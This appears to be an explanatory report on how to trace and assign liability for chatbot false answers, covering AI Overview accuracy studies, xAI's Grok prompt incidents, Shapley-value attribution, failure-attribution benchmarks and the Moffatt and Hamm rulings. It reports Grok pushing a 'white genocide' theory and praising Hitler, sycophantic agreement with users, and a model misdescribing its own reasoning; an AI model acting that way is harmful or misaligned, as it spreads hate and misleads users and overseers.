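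The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. Those pages supported 89% of the claims, explicitly or in looser terms. Another 7.0% appeared on none of the pages, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about the remaining 1.4%. One overview stated that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, although a source described a flight around it without entering orbit. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews that the researchers could check.

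The 11% is probably too high. The software did not read pages on social media and video sites, where some of the missing support may have been. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers collected it. But human reviewers agreed with the checking model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, and in both disagreements the model's verdict was too lenient.

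An unsupported claim may also be true. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the website AXS, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. The lack of a source doesn't show whether AXS sold them. A test that measures false answers directly needs questions with known answers.

The AI company Oumi ran such a test for *The New York Times*. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the company entered short factual questions from SimpleQA into Google and assessed 1,609 overviews that used Gemini 3. About 91% contained the right answer. Only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources, while 52% were right but included at least one unsupported claim.

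Oumi judged 33% of claims unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. The questions were different, and SimpleQA's were deliberately about obscure facts. How the two teams checked the sources may matter as much. Oumi compared each claim with the page titles, addresses and short passages that Google's links highlighted, whereas Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. A claim that appears only three paragraphs below the highlighted passage would fail Oumi's check but pass theirs.

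Oumi sells tools for detecting hallucinations, so it benefits from alarming results. According to The Decoder, Google said that the study had "serious holes". Google has also objected that SimpleQA's questions are unlike what people search for and that the set contains errors. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version.

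The results also show how much a product can reduce false answers. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly when it had no documents to consult, while Oumi found wrong answers in about 9% of the overviews. The comparison is rough, because Google uses a customised model for its overviews and Oumi could assess fewer than half of the questions. But a search engine that finds the right page most of the time probably prevents many more false answers than it causes.

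Results were mixed when Google kept its overviews but moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On 158 questions that Oumi compared before and after the move, right answers rose from 89% to 94%, but right answers with full support fell from 52% to 38%. Google may have changed other parts of the system between the two rounds, so the new model is only one possible explanation. The sample is also small.

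### One finished answer at the top of the page

A list of search results lets readers choose a source, and conflicting headlines show them that something is in dispute. An AI Overview replaces that choice with a single summary above everything else. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who reads only the summary cannot detect when it contradicts its own source. This layout does not affect whether the summary is true, but it makes a false one more likely to go unnoticed.

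Few people seem to check these answers. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, without making users more satisfied. Scrolling down may not help a doubtful reader much, because 29.8% of the websites cited in the overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query.

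Google displays a notice that AI responses may include mistakes, but withholding the overview is probably a more effective safeguard. The company says it withholds overviews on sensitive or fast-changing subjects and when it lacks confidence in the quality of the answer. In the data from Xu and colleagues, overviews appeared for 7.5% of queries about politics and 26.6% of those about health. They also appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, compared with 9.5% of other queries.

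Tarn's chat window has no list of results to fall back on, so the contractor would have to build an equivalent. When the search finds nothing, the window could show a link to the returns section and a phone number, without having the model generate any text.

### What xAI changed in Grok's instructions

The clearest public accounts of a faulty system prompt come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts that mention its account on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

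xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In the company's words, quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the text of the change or name the person who made it. Grok itself gave users a version of the instruction, but as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* warns, a chatbot is not a reliable witness to its own prompt.

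xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI would also stop employees from editing prompts without a review and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another episode in February, so its review process had already failed once.

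In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Many of these posts were hateful opinions rather than false statements of fact, but xAI's investigation shows in unusual detail how a few lines of text can change a chatbot's output. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the problem to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update added old instructions that the company had meant to retire. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X.

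The statement lists the instructions, and the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces them. Some would have suited any cautious chatbot, such as those to seek the truth and to admit when it was guessing. Another told Grok not to provide links or citations. To find the harmful lines, xAI's staff removed or altered parts of the text and compared the results. They identified three, which told Grok to speak plainly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI concluded that these three together led Grok to echo whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

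xAI was careful to separate all this from the model. It called the update "independent of the underlying language model" and pointed out that no other service using its models had been affected. It also described its normal testing, in which staff examine a new model alone and then again after connecting it to the X account with its prompt and tools. The old instructions entered through a later software change.

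The company deleted them, reran the posts that had set Grok off, added monitoring and new checks before release, and promised to publish the new prompt. The prompt history that xAI had published since May had not exposed the problem beforehand. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about the politically correct did not appear in it. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever the company puts a new prompt into use. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed the published prompt over the weekend before the incident to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company's explanation does not mention that change, and Czopek thinks that Grok's training probably also played a part.

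### Would another model have resisted?

According to xAI, the instructions changed but the model did not. That explains when the posts began, but it explains less well why three rather vague lines were enough to cause them. None of the three mentioned Hitler or Jews, and the same list included instructions to be truthful and neutral. The model's training determined how it responded to the combination.

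xAI's experiments varied the instructions and kept Grok. The company did not report the opposite experiment, in which another model receives the same lines and the same posts. The nearest evidence comes from other tests, and it suggests that the result could have been very different. The models in KnownLieBench differed widely in how often they obeyed an instruction to lie. The request for brevity in Phare had no significant effect on six of the 17 models. Neither test used anything like Grok's instructions, so they cannot show which models would have stayed polite.

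Musk blamed the model. On 12 July, the same day as the company's statement on X, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. He may have meant Grok's general tendencies rather than the events of 8 July, so he did not necessarily contradict his company. But if the model had such tendencies, the old instructions brought them out rather than creating them.

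Another fault that month involved the model, the search and the prompt. Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet. It found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, which came from Grok's own bad output the week before, and gave that as its name. xAI fixed the problem by adding instructions to the prompt that told the model to avoid searching for outside sources about its own identity and not to trust them, although nothing in the prompt had told Grok to use that name.

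For xAI, the distinction mostly decides which of its teams needs to make changes, because the company trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the account. At Tarn, it could decide who pays. If the contractor told the bot to match the customer's tone, and the bot then agreed with a customer who wrongly assumed that sale items were excluded, the developer could blame the instruction. The contractor could reply that other models follow it without getting the facts wrong. Both could be right, and the developer's rules on when a model should refuse an instruction would not settle how the two should share the loss.

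## How can one tell which layer caused a particular false answer?

xAI traced Grok's posts to three lines of its prompt by removing parts of the text and comparing the results. This was a counterfactual test, in which an investigator changes one layer, holds the rest fixed and sees whether the false answer still appears. Tarn's new agency could use the same method in September to explain what the bot told the customer in July. It would first recover the records, then rerun the question many times, change one layer at a time, and finally change the layers in combination.

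### Recovering the July conversation

The agency cannot tell from a transcript of the chat alone whether the model invented the sentence about sale items, copied it from a document, misread a document or followed an instruction. It needs the full text that the model received, including the system prompt, the documents from the search and any earlier messages. It also needs the dated version of the model, its settings, a copy of the document store from July, and the model's reply before and after the filter.

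These records can settle part of the question before anyone reruns the system. If the current returns page was in the input, the search worked and the model misread the page. If last year's page was there, the model probably copied it. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing systems that answer from documents. The tool runs checks like these in a fixed order and assigns each wrong answer a single main cause. This is convenient for sorting thousands of errors, but it can hide a second fault because the tool stops at the first failed check.

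In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing records hinder the search for a cause. They collected 220 failures from AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and had experts mark the step that caused each one. An automated investigator found the right step in 17% of cases when it was given only each step's output, and in 30% when it was also given the inputs and the system's configuration. In an older collection of 184 failures that recorded only outputs, they judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of cases. In the Hamm case, a lawsuit over a chatbot's answers, the defendant claimed that the cause could not be found. Such a claim may be true, but a deployer that keeps only transcripts is partly responsible for the difficulty.

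Old versions of the model also disappear. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it can retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It plans to switch off GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, most investigators could test only a successor, which might answer differently. OpenAI also plans to end support for prompts stored on its platform on 30 November 2026, and has told customers to move the text into their own code. A contractor who kept the only copy there could lose the instructions as well as the model. A deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights can avoid losing the model by keeping a copy.

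### Running the same question many times

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most probable word, but the answers may still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each step. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while adding 0.1 after the subtraction gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change one word and, as a result, the rest of the reply. Tarn's customer might therefore have received a correct answer when the server was less busy.

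One rerun proves little. If the bot gives the false answer in 40% of runs, a single rerun will be right 60% of the time, and five reruns will all be right about 8% of the time. Even 100 runs give only a rough estimate, since 40 false answers would be consistent with a true rate of about 30% to 50%.

The agency should start with the customer's exact message and then try other wordings. *HACK* (2025) describes experiments in which changes to the prompt, such as deliberate typos or a different persona, could induce wrong answers to questions that a model had the knowledge to answer correctly. Someone also has to check every reply against the returns policy that applied in July, and count refusals separately.

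### Changing one layer at a time

Suppose the agency reruns the July setup 100 times and gets 40 false answers. It then tries three fixes separately, with 100 runs each. A better model (M) leaves 30 false answers. A better prompt (P), which tells the bot to admit when it has found no policy, leaves 16. Adding the missing returns page (D) leaves 10.

Adding the page removed at least 30 of every 40 false answers, so the chance that it would have prevented the particular answer in July was at least 75%. The same calculation gives at least 60% for the prompt and 25% for the model. The percentages add up to more than 100 because more than one fix could have prevented the same answer.

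The result for the model is the least certain. With 100 runs in each group, the drop from 40 to 30 has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. Running each version 1,000 times would reduce the margin to about four points. The rest of the example treats the rates as exact.

Holding everything else fixed is harder when a chatbot searches several times and chooses each search in light of the last. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a known fault in one search, let the system continue, and tested whether different methods could find the fault. In 51 failures with a wrong fact planted in the second search, repairing one search while freezing the others located the fault 59% of the time. Repairing a search and letting the system continue freely located it only 14% of the time, probably because later searches can correct the answer even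 when the investigator has repaired the wrong step. A model that only read the log located it 49% of the time, which was not significantly worse than repairing one search with the others frozen. Each method had the correct answer for comparison, which a real investigator may lack.

A new model may also work badly with a prompt written for the old one. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined several models with several harnesses, the software around a model, and ran each task four times. On a set of coding tasks in the harness Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36% and MiniMax M3 scored 31%. In OpenCode, MiniMax led by 63% to 32%. Comparing the models in only one harness would have led an investigator to the wrong conclusion about the other.

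There is no general rule about which layer matters more. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), changing the model shifted scores by 16.8 points, while changing the harness shifted them by only 4.9 to 7.2. In the coding test, however, changing the harness alone shifted MiniMax's score by 32 points. Both studies measured success at tasks rather than false answers. Total scores can also hide changes in the type of failure. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that a new harness often changed the type of failure rather than reducing all types equally. If the agency's fix replaced ten invented answers with ten misread ones, the total would stay the same, even though the fix had worked and exposed another fault.

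### Testing the fixes in combination

With three possible fixes there are eight setups to test, including the original. Suppose that the agency gets these results.

| Fixes applied | False answers per 100 runs | False answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| M | 30 | 10 |
| P | 16 | 24 |
| D | 10 | 30 |
| M and P | 8 | 32 |
| M and D | 6 | 34 |
| P and D | 5 | 35 |
| M, P and D | 2 | 38 |

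Applied separately, the three fixes remove 10, 24 and 30 false answers, which add up to 64. Applied together, they remove only 38, because more than one fix can remove the same false answer. For example, a bot that has the returns page seldom needs an instruction about what to do when the page is missing.

Because of this overlap, the result depends on the starting point. The agency could instead begin with the fully repaired bot and undo one fix at a time. Undoing M would add 3 false answers, undoing P would add 4 and undoing D would add 6, for a total of 13. The better prompt therefore accounts for 24 false answers when the agency starts from the original bot but 4 when it starts from the repaired one, so someone who wants to play down a fault can start from the repaired bot.

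The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by considering every order in which the fixes could be applied. For each order, the agency counts how many further false answers each fix removes when it is added. It then averages each fix's counts across all the orders.

| Order | Removed by M | Removed by P | Removed by D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
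| M, P, D | 10 | 22 | 6 | 38 |
| M, D, P | 10 | 4 | 24 | 38 |
| P, M, D | 8 | 24 | 6 | 38 |
| P, D, M | 3 | 24 | 11 | 38 |
| D, M, P | 4 | 4 | 30 | 38 |
| D, P, M | 3 | 5 | 30 | 38 |
| **Average** | **6.33** | **13.83** | **17.83** | **38** |

In the first row, for example, the better model cuts false answers from 40 to 30, a drop of 10. The prompt then cuts them to 8, a drop of 22, and the page cuts them to 2, a drop of 6. The column for M adds up to 38, which divided by 6 gives 6.33. The other two columns add up to 83 and 107, which give 13.83 and 17.83. Apart from rounding, the shares now add up to the 38 false answers that the fixes can remove. The missing page accounts for about 47% of them, the prompt for 36% and the model for 17%.

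*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the same method to measure what each model adds to a team, lists four properties that only this method combines. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors receive equal shares, and a contributor that never changes the result receives nothing. Fourth, if the agency worked out the shares for tents and boots separately and added them, it would get the same shares as for both products together.

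A share can also be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent built on a small model. On a set of questions that required several facts, the planning component lowered accuracy by about three points on average. On maths problems, the best combination used three components and scored 43%, while all five scored 24%. A contractor who adds every available safeguard to a bot could therefore make it worse.

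Testing every combination soon becomes laborious, because each extra layer doubles the number of setups. Ten layers would require 1,024 setups and, at 100 runs each, more than 100,000 answers to mark. The agency could save work by grouping layers. If it treated the prompt and the page as a single product fix, the product would receive 31.5 and the model 6.5, almost the same division as before.

The shares also depend on the replacements. The 6.33 for M comes from comparing July's model with one particular alternative. An alternative that nearly always declined to answer when it found no policy would probably have removed many more false answers, which would have given the same July model a larger share. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could propose a poor replacement, so any report of such shares should name the model, prompt and documents used for comparison.

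### Why these shares do not measure blame

A Shapley value is assigned to a fix, and several people may be responsible for the problem that one fix corrects. The missing page has the largest share, 17.83, but Tarn moved the page, and the old contractor ran the search and didn't report it when it failed. The figure doesn't divide the fault between them, and it would be the same if a hacker had deleted the page.

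The calculation also leaves out the other conditions for blame, such as foresight and a breach of duty, so the developer may still be to blame despite having a small share, and a large share does not prove that anyone is to blame. If a power cut had erased the page minutes before the customer asked, its share would be just as large, but there might be nobody to blame.

### When either of two faults would have been enough

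The averages describe many runs. To explain a single answer, lawyers often ask whether it would have occurred "but for" a given fault. Suppose the search had returned last year's page, which excluded sale items from returns, and the system prompt had also instructed the bot to refuse returns on them. Either fault alone would have produced the false answer, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

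*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, starts from a theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Roughly, A caused B if B would depend on A after some change to the other circumstances. The paper then measures A's degree of responsibility for B as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. The agency has to change one other thing, the instruction, before the answer depends on the wrong page, so k is 1 and the page scores 1/2. The instruction also scores 1/2, for the same reason.

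Chockler and Halpern illustrate the measure with an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters scores 1. Their scores add up to 6 because they are not shares of a total. Similarly, if a chatbot's false answer required both a missing page and a model that guesses, fixing either fault would have prevented it, so each scores 1. The Shapley value would instead split the responsibility, giving each fault 1/2.

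The theory has a further condition for cases in which one cause takes effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle, but it did not, so he scores 0. The same could happen at Tarn if the software skipped the search whenever the prompt already covered a topic. The wrong page would then never have reached the model, and only the instruction would have caused the answer. Removing one fault at a time would not reveal this, because the bot would still give the false answer in both tests, but a log of what the model received would show that the page was not there.

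*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a version of the theory that also takes into account what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. The July answer depended on both the redesign that moved the page and the model's tendency to guess. An investigator at Tarn might name the redesign because it was unusual, and overlook the tendency to guess because it was there all along.

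Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that someone could have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The person who fires it has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Courts may also consider what someone should have known, as with a doctor who overlooks a drug's well-documented side effects. The old contractor had seen the bot making up rules, so it had more reason than Tarn to expect the July answer. Chockler and Halpern accept that a moral judgement must also consider a person's intentions and alternatives, which this measure leaves out.

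### How well models find the fault in a log

This testing takes time, and researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, the collection of 184 failures that Chen and colleagues later re-examined. The failures came from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The task was to find the earliest mistake in each failure that, if corrected, would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

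GPT-4o then analysed the logs using three methods. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. The methods did better in aggregate, and for one system all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A deployer could therefore use them to decide which component to examine first, but not to explain a single customer's complaint.

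Later methods are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces errors through the map. On Who&When, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model, GLM-5.2, found only 17.9% of the steps when it read each log in one go, so most of the improvement came from the method. When researchers planted the errors, the method found 80.3% of the steps. Planted errors seem easier to find, since reading the log in one go found 69.7% of them. The type of error often determines the repair, but the method named it correctly in only 41.0% of the planted cases.

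Even people find it hard to trace where a hallucination began. In *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for the step at which an agent's false answer began and initially agreed on it in 77.9% of cases. The best of 13 models found that step in 41.1% of cases. When the hallucination came from misusing a tool, five leading commercial models averaged 11.6%. The researchers had removed cases on which four models agreed, so these figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary errors.

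The benchmarks also define the cause differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues define it as the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if it failed to catch a mistake it was supposed to catch. If a bot invents a refund rule and a filter that should compare answers with the policy lets it through, the cause is the step that invented the rule under the first definition and the filter under the second. Choosing between the definitions requires deciding what each component was supposed to do, which cannot be determined from a log.

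### Why the chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

The bot's own explanation of a wrong answer is unreliable evidence of the cause, because the bot produces it in the same way as any other reply, from the text it has been given. It usually has no record of how the search ranked the pages or what the filter removed, and it may have been switched to a different model since it gave the answer. If the customer suggests a cause, a sycophantic model may agree.

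A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. When Anthropic traced Claude's internal features, it found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of its last digit. Asked how it had done this, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. A chatbot's "admissions", such as those in the Starbuck case, a defamation dispute with an AI company, can be wrong in the same way. If Tarn's bot gives an outdated page as the cause of its answer, the agency can check whether that page was in the July input and rerun the question without it.

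## Why do courts hold the deploying organisation to its chatbot's answers?

Tarn's new agency needs logs, hundreds of reruns and some arithmetic to work out which layer caused the July answer. The customer can make a claim against the shop without any of these. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger for a chatbot's false answer, and in 2026 a German court ordered a beauty clinic to stop three false claims its chatbot had made. Neither body established which layer had failed, because the legal question was whether the answer counted as the company's own.

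### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a web page that ruled out claims after travel.

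Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The employee also wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, heard *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means carelessly giving people false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. The tribunal found all five elements of the claim.

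| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| Air Canada made it negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
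| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. Its own figures give damages of C$670.88.)

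Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in his own words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He replied that a chatbot is just part of the website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

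Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada much, because businesses are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers.

### Was it an AI chatbot at all?

*Moffatt* is less informative about language models than its fame suggests. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman cites a Canadian Bar Association article saying that the airline had not used AI to develop the chatbot. If that is right, a person may well have written the misleading reply in advance, and the case resembles one about an incorrect web page.

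The finding of negligence is also thinly explained. Rivers observed that the airline had not explained why its policy page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. These are good reasons to find that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but they don't show what Air Canada did wrong when it built or tested the bot. Sookman regrets this gap and suggests that the airline could have described the bot's training and testing, then argued that the answer was inaccurate but not negligent. He expects later cases to focus on this point.

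Courts held businesses to the output of their machines long before chatbots existed. In a 1972 American case that Sookman discusses, an appeals court bound an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had produced. The court reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions that people give it. That reasoning fits a scripted chatbot better than a language model, which can produce a statement that nobody wrote. A court needs a different reason to hold a deployer to a hallucination, and the German case provides one.

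### The clinic and the specialist titles

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections and laser therapy. Its two managing directors are doctors who call themselves Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training in one field of medicine and passed an exam.

On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about their qualifications. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then specialists in aesthetic medicine, and finally specialists in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist. All three answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

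A week later, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent the company a warning letter. Aesthetify immediately had the chatbot switched off. It later brought the bot back with a new prompt instruction to respond neutrally to questions containing the word *Facharzt*, and a filter that removed the word from answers. The company admitted that the statements were false and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it refused to promise, subject to a penalty, not to repeat them. It also refused to pay the association's €260 in costs. The association sued.

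According to Aesthetify, an outside contractor had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, using only the company's website texts and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that these texts contained no false claim about the directors' titles, but the chatbot still gave a false answer.

The chatbot may have invented the titles, but it may also have misread a true statement. Aesthetify's website had at some point advertised other current or former doctors there as specialists, including one in plastic surgery. If the search retrieved that passage, the model could have given the directors a colleague's title. The case could be decided without establishing which of these happened.

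On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (case 4 UKl 3/25) found that all three answers were misleading commercial practices under Germany's Unfair Competition Act. It banned the company from repeating them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered the company to pay the €260.

### Autonomy and the untraceable cause

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The court accepted that nobody at the clinic had chosen or checked the individual replies. For the court, the relevant decision came earlier, when the company and its contractor put a chatbot with this configuration on the website.

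The court in Hamm relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a website that generated contracts from users' entries. The Federal Court had treated the output as the conduct of the business that offered it, even though the software produced each contract automatically. The Hamm court acknowledged that the contract generator assembled passages written by people and that the chatbot might not have. It did not think this difference mattered, since both programs handled each request without human involvement.

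The comparison is weakest here because a lawyer could have read every passage in the contract generator before launch, but nobody can read every answer a language model might give. The court's better argument was that the clinic controlled the chatbot. The test for control applies to language models as well as scripts. As the law firm Härting explains it, the answers count as the deployer's own conduct if the deployer is responsible for the tool and can exert sufficient influence over it.

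The court in Hamm treated the clinic's quick repair as the main evidence of its control. Because the clinic had easily had the bot changed to stop giving these answers, the court concluded that it had decisive influence over what the bot told customers. The court also used the repair to show that a precaution was feasible. American federal courts allow evidence of a later repair on either point if the defendant disputes it, although they bar such evidence as proof of negligence, partly so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs.

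The clinic also argued that the answer could not be treated as its own conduct because the cause was impossible to trace. The answer, it said, might have come from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination. The court replied that it made no legal difference whether an outsider could follow how the chatbot reached its answers. According to CMS in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would therefore be responsible even if the chatbot had been programmed only with correct data.

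The reply is convincing for an order to stop. Whatever caused the false statement, it appeared on the clinic's website and promoted the clinic's services, and the clinic could prevent it from appearing again. The clinic was also responsible for fixing one possible cause, the missing safeguards. The reply would be less convincing if the association had wanted to prove that the clinic was to blame, because blame depends on what the clinic could have known and done beforehand.

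### Could the clinic have foreseen the answer?

Aesthetify argued that even a careful business would have had no reason to guard against these answers before anyone complained. It relied on rules that limit a company's duty to prevent wrongdoing by others, such as sellers on an online marketplace. It also cited a 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling on Google's autocomplete suggestions, in which Google's liability depended on whether it had breached a duty to check.

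The court found that these rules did not apply. They concern companies that make it possible for a third party to break the law, and a chatbot is not a third party. The clinic had committed the infringement itself.

The judges then decided that the clinic would lose even if the rules did apply. People considering a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported for years on procedures that went wrong. The clinic knew this, since it advertised the titles of the doctors who had them. It should therefore have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate the answer. The fix proved easy, so the clinic could reasonably have made it before launch. The court also applied particularly strict standards because the case concerned health care.

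Using a contractor did not change the result. Under the Unfair Competition Act, a company is responsible for infringements by those who work on its behalf, so the court asked what the clinic or the firm that programmed the bot should have recognised. Tarn's old contractor had actually seen the bot making up rules. Under the same approach, the shop could not excuse itself by showing that the contractor had not told it.

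The court's reasoning about foreseeability goes further than the tribunal's in *Moffatt* because it identifies a specific precaution that the clinic had not taken. However, the court did not have to decide how much care a deployer owes for a question that nobody would have expected. A clinic can expect a question about its doctors' titles, and a shop can expect one about returns, but neither can anticipate every question.

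### Do users know that AI makes mistakes?

Finally, the clinic argued that the false answers could not have influenced anyone's decision, because people know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct.

The court replied that there was no general experience of this kind. In its view, many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines are less likely to make mistakes than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot for its customers if it had expected them to distrust the answers.

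The judges cited no research on public trust, and attitudes may differ between users and change over time. But people can know that AI in general makes mistakes and still believe a clinic's chatbot about the clinic's own doctors. The argument about the profiles, like Air Canada's argument about its policy page, is weak because a customer who has to look up every answer elsewhere gains little from asking the chatbot.

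### Leading questions

The court did not decide whether a company would be liable if a user provoked the false answer with a slanted question. It found that the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were not slanted or suggestive, although one asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and a sycophantic model might simply have agreed.

Later courts will probably have to draw this line more carefully because, in the Phare tests, a user's confident tone alone could make a model more likely to accept a false claim. If Tarn's customer wrongly but sincerely assumed that the shop refused returns on sale items, her question would be leading, but correcting such assumptions is part of customer service. Someone who rewords a prompt fifty times to get an embarrassing screenshot has a much weaker complaint and has probably not relied on the answer.

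### What the ruling does not settle

*The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) compares the two cases and suggests that courts may effectively be holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for what chatbots tell visitors to their websites. That fairly describes the Hamm court's main reasoning, but the court ordered the clinic to stop making the statements and pay €260, and a claim for damages under the same German act requires intent or negligence. *Moffatt* did award damages, and negligence was one of the five elements of that claim. A deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could therefore still have a defence against paying damages, although the Hamm court's view of what a careful clinic would have done shows how hard that defence might be to establish.

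Both decisions also carry limited authority. DLA Piper points out that neither comes from a high-level court, and the firm found no similar American decision as of June 2026. A 2025 California law (AB 316) already rules out one of the arguments by barring defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

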